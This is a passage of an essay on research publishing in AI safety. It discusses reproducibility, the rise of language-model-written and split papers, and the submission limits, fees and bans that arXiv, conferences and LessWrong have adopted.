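Direct tests have been less encouraging about code. Collberg and Proebsting could run the code of only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it, before checking the results. Raff wrote new programs from the descriptions in 255 papers and reproduced 63.4% of them. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages shouldn't be compared, but both show that a link to code doesn't guarantee a result.

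Even if every paper's results could be reproduced, readers couldn't tell from that whether a paper was one part of a split study, though open files would make it easier to spot papers that use the same data.

A reproducible experiment can also lead to a false conclusion. If a team tests its defence with weak attacks, others can repeat the test exactly and get the same high score, even though the defence will fail against a stronger attack. Other researchers exposed the failed defences by trying harder tests, which is much easier when the original team has released its model. The RobustBench team has made this even easier by collecting the most robust models in one place, where anyone can load them with a line of code.

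Many studies of language models can't benefit from this openness. Even if a safety researcher publishes every prompt and line of code, nobody can repeat an experiment on a commercial model that the company has since changed. Coakley and colleagues' figures end in 2024 and don't measure this problem. Companies could reduce it by keeping old versions available to researchers, and authors could repeat their main experiment on at least one model that others can download.

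## Papers written with language models, and the limits venues have set

Since 2024, language models have made it much easier to produce a paper, whether or not there is any research behind it. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) reports that Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used OpenAI's Prism tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never performed.

When papers take less work to write, splitting a project becomes more worthwhile, especially if the project is short, as we saw in the splitting model. It also becomes easier to write up leftover work, finish good papers sooner, and write papers with nothing to report. We can't tell from a rise in output which of these people are doing.

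### Good writing as a sign of good work

Readers with little time have long judged papers partly by how they are written. This worked reasonably well when clear, well-referenced prose took skill and effort, because people who wrote carefully had usually done careful research too. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, told Singh (2025) that experienced moderators could often judge a submission at a glance by looking for signs that its author knew the field and its earlier work.

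Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. Ginsparg says that the abstract and even single paragraphs of such papers can look reasonable, and that a reader finds the missing steps only by trying to follow the argument. Moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day don't have time to do that.

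A machine-written paper can also be correct and still not help readers much. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complains that some of these papers explain their results badly, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* He says he now needs AI tools to find the valuable papers among each day's new ones.

Research agents, which are language models that can run code and carry out long tasks, make it easier to run experiments as well as to write papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues set agents to work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that agents do engineering more easily than the work that makes a result worth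 publishing. Publication counts would still include papers with such results unless reviewers rejected them.

Agents could also make splitting less attractive if they save more time on research than on writing, because starting another project would become quicker relative to dividing the last one into more papers. If they save more time on writing, splitting would become more attractive.

### Output after people start using language models

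*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how language models affect researchers' output. The team collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They treated an author's first abstract with word patterns typical of a language model as the moment of adoption. They then compared each adopter's output before and after adoption with the output of similar authors who had not adopted.

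Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to non-adopters. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43.0% on arXiv and almost 90% on bioRxiv and SSRN. These researchers probably had the most to gain from help with English, so their extra papers are not necessarily padding.

Faster writing alone could explain the rise on arXiv. If writing had taken 27% of the time behind each paper and now took none, the same person could finish about 36% more papers with as much research in each. Writing still takes some time, so either it used to take more than 27% of the time or people are also putting less research into each paper. Kusumegi and colleagues didn't examine whether the additional papers came from split projects.

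They also warn that they haven't shown cause and effect. Someone might start using a language model because they already have several papers to write. An author also has to post a paper to be identified as an adopter, so adoption tends to be dated to a productive period. The arXiv figure leaves out the core AI subjects, where most AI safety preprints presumably belong, and the data end before more advanced reasoning models arrived.

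They also found that papers with more complex writing, by which they mean longer sentences and words, were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024 if they showed no signs of language model use, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so it does apply to machine learning.

Adopting language models also had benefits. Authors became about 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), a study of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, looks for wider changes, such as a narrower range of topics.

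### What one journal found in its own submissions

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* since January 2021, including the ones that reviewers rejected, which preprint data can't identify. Pangram, a commercial detector, scored each abstract from 0 to 100% for signs of AI writing. In an earlier independent test, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts.

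The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. Half of that earlier period came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the full rise may be larger. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more of it account for the whole increase. Some of those authors would surely have submitted anyway and only changed how they write.

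| Signs of AI writing in the abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT's release | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of language models did not visibly hurt a paper's chances, while papers with mostly machine-written abstracts rarely got far in editorial review. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. Authors who used AI heavily may therefore mostly be those whose papers editors would have rejected anyway. Relatively few authors submit both kinds of paper, so this test could have missed a real effect.

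In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas gave business schools an incentive to publish in a list of leading journals by ranking them on their output there. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools whose output in those journals then rose sharply, and matched each with a school that had a similar earlier record but no such rise. After ChatGPT's release, submissions with AI writing increased more from the 48 schools than from their matches.

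This suggests that when writing gets easier, people who are rewarded for publication counts use the change to publish more. The measure of incentives is rough, as Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A school that simply hired many more researchers after 2005 would also appear to have responded to the ranking, and would keep submitting more papers. The study also didn't check whether projects had been split into several papers.

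Submissions to other journals have also risen, most steeply at the smallest. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reported that journals receiving fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 got 81% more in the first quarter of 2026, while those receiving more than 1,500 got 20% more. Part of the difference is probably an artefact. Some journals will have been in the smallest group because they received unusually few submissions in 2025, and their numbers would have recovered without AI.

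### arXiv's record September

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In September 2026 it received 40,363. The number had taken eight years to double and then doubled again in two. The total for September 2025 was 26,646, so most of the latest rise came in the past year.

arXiv received 270,685 submissions from January to September 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints*. The trend is less steep than September alone suggests, since that month was about 40% above the average for the previous eight. The artificial intelligence section has grown fastest, by more than six times in two years, according to The Insider.

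Between 150 and 300 volunteers moderate arXiv's roughly 1,300 daily submissions, or about four to nine each per day. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September. According to Ginsparg, rejection rates were low and stable until 2023 and have risen sharply since. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held back for a closer look has risen even faster. The rise in rejections is probably due to both worse papers and stricter moderation.

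People at arXiv have given different accounts of who is responsible. In 2025 Ginsparg said the surge came mainly from new submitters, not from long-standing contributors lowering their standards. Boboris points to a sharp rise in submissions per author. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who send many poor papers. All three could be right, since people who were new in 2025 may since have become frequent submitters. But a limit per person does little about large numbers of newcomers who each submit one bad paper, though it can restrain prolific established authors whom a check on newcomers would miss.

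The Insider also reports that arXiv moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow subjects and work that has been artificially split into several papers. This is one of the few direct observations of slicing from people who read submissions in bulk. It covers every field on arXiv, and nobody has published a count of such papers.

### Four arXiv rules in twelve months

Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced or tightened four rules. The table compares them with two conference rules by the burden each adds when someone splits a project into three papers.

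| From | Rule | Extra cost of three papers instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | arXiv computer science takes reviews and position papers only after peer review | None, unless one of the three is a review or position paper |
| January 2026 | First-time arXiv submitters need an endorsement from an established author | None after the endorsement |
| May 2026 | arXiv bans authors for a year over unchecked AI output | None, if the authors check their text |
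| October 2026 | arXiv takes two submissions a month from each submitter | A second uploader, or a wait until next month |
| 2026 conference | IJCAI charges $100 per submission, unless none of the authors has another one there | $300 |
| 2026 conference | ICML requires overlapping papers submitted together to cite and discuss each other | A paragraph or two in each paper |

arXiv explained its rule on reviews and position papers in a notice, *Attention Authors* (2025). Language models had made papers fast and easy to write, "especially papers not introducing new research results", in a passage that HKUST Library quotes. The rule therefore acts on a kind of paper, and catches a position paper that somebody spent a year writing by hand as well as one that took a minute.

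This could do considerable harm to AI safety, because many of the field's arguments about policy and research priorities appear as position papers. In 2025, Rando and colleagues released their critique of research on attacks, which ICML published in 2026. Under the new rule, arXiv would have made them wait for ICML's decision. Stanford Digital Repository has offered to host such papers immediately for Stanford authors. People without a university affiliation can use a general repository or a forum, but fewer researchers will see their work there.

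Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required newcomers to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Before then, an email address from a recognised institution was enough for a first submission (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, newcomers can get the endorsement automatically if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted (arXiv, *Math Endorsement*).

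Fellows in a programme such as MATS can usually ask their mentor for an endorsement. A self-taught researcher who knows nobody in the field has a harder time, however good their paper is. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that the endorsement system unfairly disadvantages people like them, and proposes letting newcomers submit provisionally while arXiv reviews the work itself. The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and reports that arXiv answered "we cannot make exceptions". The proposal is fair in principle, but it would add work for the moderators the rule was meant to relieve.

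arXiv's submissions went on growing after January, so endorsement didn't stop the surge. It might have slowed it. Nobody outside arXiv can tell without separate monthly figures for first-time submitters, which would be easy to publish.

### Bans for unchecked text

In May 2026, Dietterich announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output. His examples were invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web called it the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform, but Sigurðsson describes it as stricter enforcement of existing policy.

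Dietterich also said that after a ban, authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept each paper before they could submit it to arXiv. Sigurðsson later said that arXiv requires this only in some cases and typically lifts the requirement after three such papers.

The ban penalizes careless authors, but one who quickly checks the references can still submit a paper with no substance, or split a good paper into three. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson himself says that detection tools are useful only for a short time, because AI tools improve and authors adapt. arXiv has not released figures that would show whether invented references have become rarer since May.

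The rule may also improve authorship practices. arXiv normally holds everyone who agreed to be listed on a paper responsible for its contents, so a mentor who signs ten fellows' papers could lose access for a year because one fellow pasted in a false reference. That gives the mentor a strong reason to read all ten or sign fewer. But the penalty is harsh for co-authors who wrote a different part of the paper in good faith.

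### Two submissions a month

arXiv's newest rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026 and covers every subject, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month. Rejected papers count towards the two because moderators have spent time on them. A separate limit of three papers under review at once has applied since 2024. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out how many papers an author with AI assistance can reasonably submit.

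A paper counts only against the allowance of the person who uploads it. telescoper (2026), a blogger who writes about astronomy, expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to upload. Small teams can do the same. Two co-authors can post 48 papers a year between them, far more than the six posted by the researcher in the earlier example who splits every project. Five people could have uploaded all 113 papers that Algoverse's founder claimed for 2025 without exceeding the limit.

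The limit will therefore mostly affect people who post many papers alone, who are probably the ones moderators most want to slow down. It could also affect an independent researcher with several finished papers and no co-author to upload the third, but waiting a month is a much smaller burden than finding an endorser.

The rule began a week ago, so its effects can't be measured yet. Gault (2026) reported that moderators were struggling to keep up, and a shorter queue would be a success by that standard. Following everyone who used to post more than two papers a month would be more informative. The limit has reduced slicing if they start combining results into longer papers, but if their co-authors start uploading more, it has only changed which accounts the papers come from.

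### What conferences charge and forbid

Conferences have more power over paper splitting because authors lose something when a conference rejects their work. For several years, AAAI has limited each author to ten submissions. This limit restrains the head of a very large laboratory but not a fellow who splits one project into three papers.

IJCAI, which met jointly with the European conference ECAI in 2026, charged $100 for each submission but waived the fee for a paper if none of its authors appeared on any other submission. A team that submitted one paper paid nothing, but the same team owed $300 if it split the work into three. Of all the rules here, this one most directly puts a price on splitting. The fee is low for a university but considerable for a student in a poor country. It also applied to people who had not split their work, since a student with a single paper lost the waiver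 if their supervisor was an author on another submission.

A fee or cap applies equally to slices of one project and papers from separate projects, while overlap rules are meant to distinguish them. ICML's rule on citing simultaneous papers allows companion papers if they are disclosed, but treats undisclosed slices as a violation. ICML and NeurIPS also classify thin slicing as misconduct, though they define the term differently.

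These rules are hard to enforce because a reviewer may never see the second slice, so the organisers have to compare papers by the same authors, probably with software. Authors can also avoid the rule on simultaneous papers by sending one slice to ICML in January and another to NeurIPS in May. NeurIPS would then have to judge the second as a contribution in its own right.

ICLR's policy for its 2026 conference required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for any errors. *Flooded Zones Part 1* reports that Pangram's developers analysed about 19,000 ICLR submissions and found that 9% were more than half AI-written. They also classed 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But if the figure for reviews is even roughly right, thin papers face less scrutiny than the number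 of reviewers suggests.

There is no known before-and-after comparison for any of these conference rules. A simple one would count how many submissions shared an author with another submission before and after IJCAI introduced its $100 fee. That wouldn't identify split papers, but it would show whether the fee changed how authors submit.

### Forum posts and a new journal

LessWrong faced the same problem earlier than most conferences, because anyone can post there. Under its March 2025 policy, people who write with AI help should spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post. They should also leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand, and avoid typical chatbot style. Moderators reject first posts that appear to be mostly written by a model.

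Moderators can't check how long an author spent on a post, so they judge by style. This is hard on newcomers who used a model to correct their English, the people who gained most in Kusumegi and colleagues' data. Moderators are more likely to give the benefit of the doubt to a regular user with a good record. The policy doesn't stop anyone from splitting one finding across five posts written without a model. That may not matter much on a forum, because few funders count posts.

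In 2026, organisers also announced a philanthropically funded journal for alignment research. It is too new to have changed many people's publishing habits. It could reduce the side effects of arXiv's rules, since a position paper that passes its review would qualify for arXiv's computer science section. It could also remove a reason for splitting papers if it allows more than the nine pages of a conference paper. Researchers will write these longer papers only if funders and fellowship programmes give one long article at least as much credit as the three preprints it replaces.
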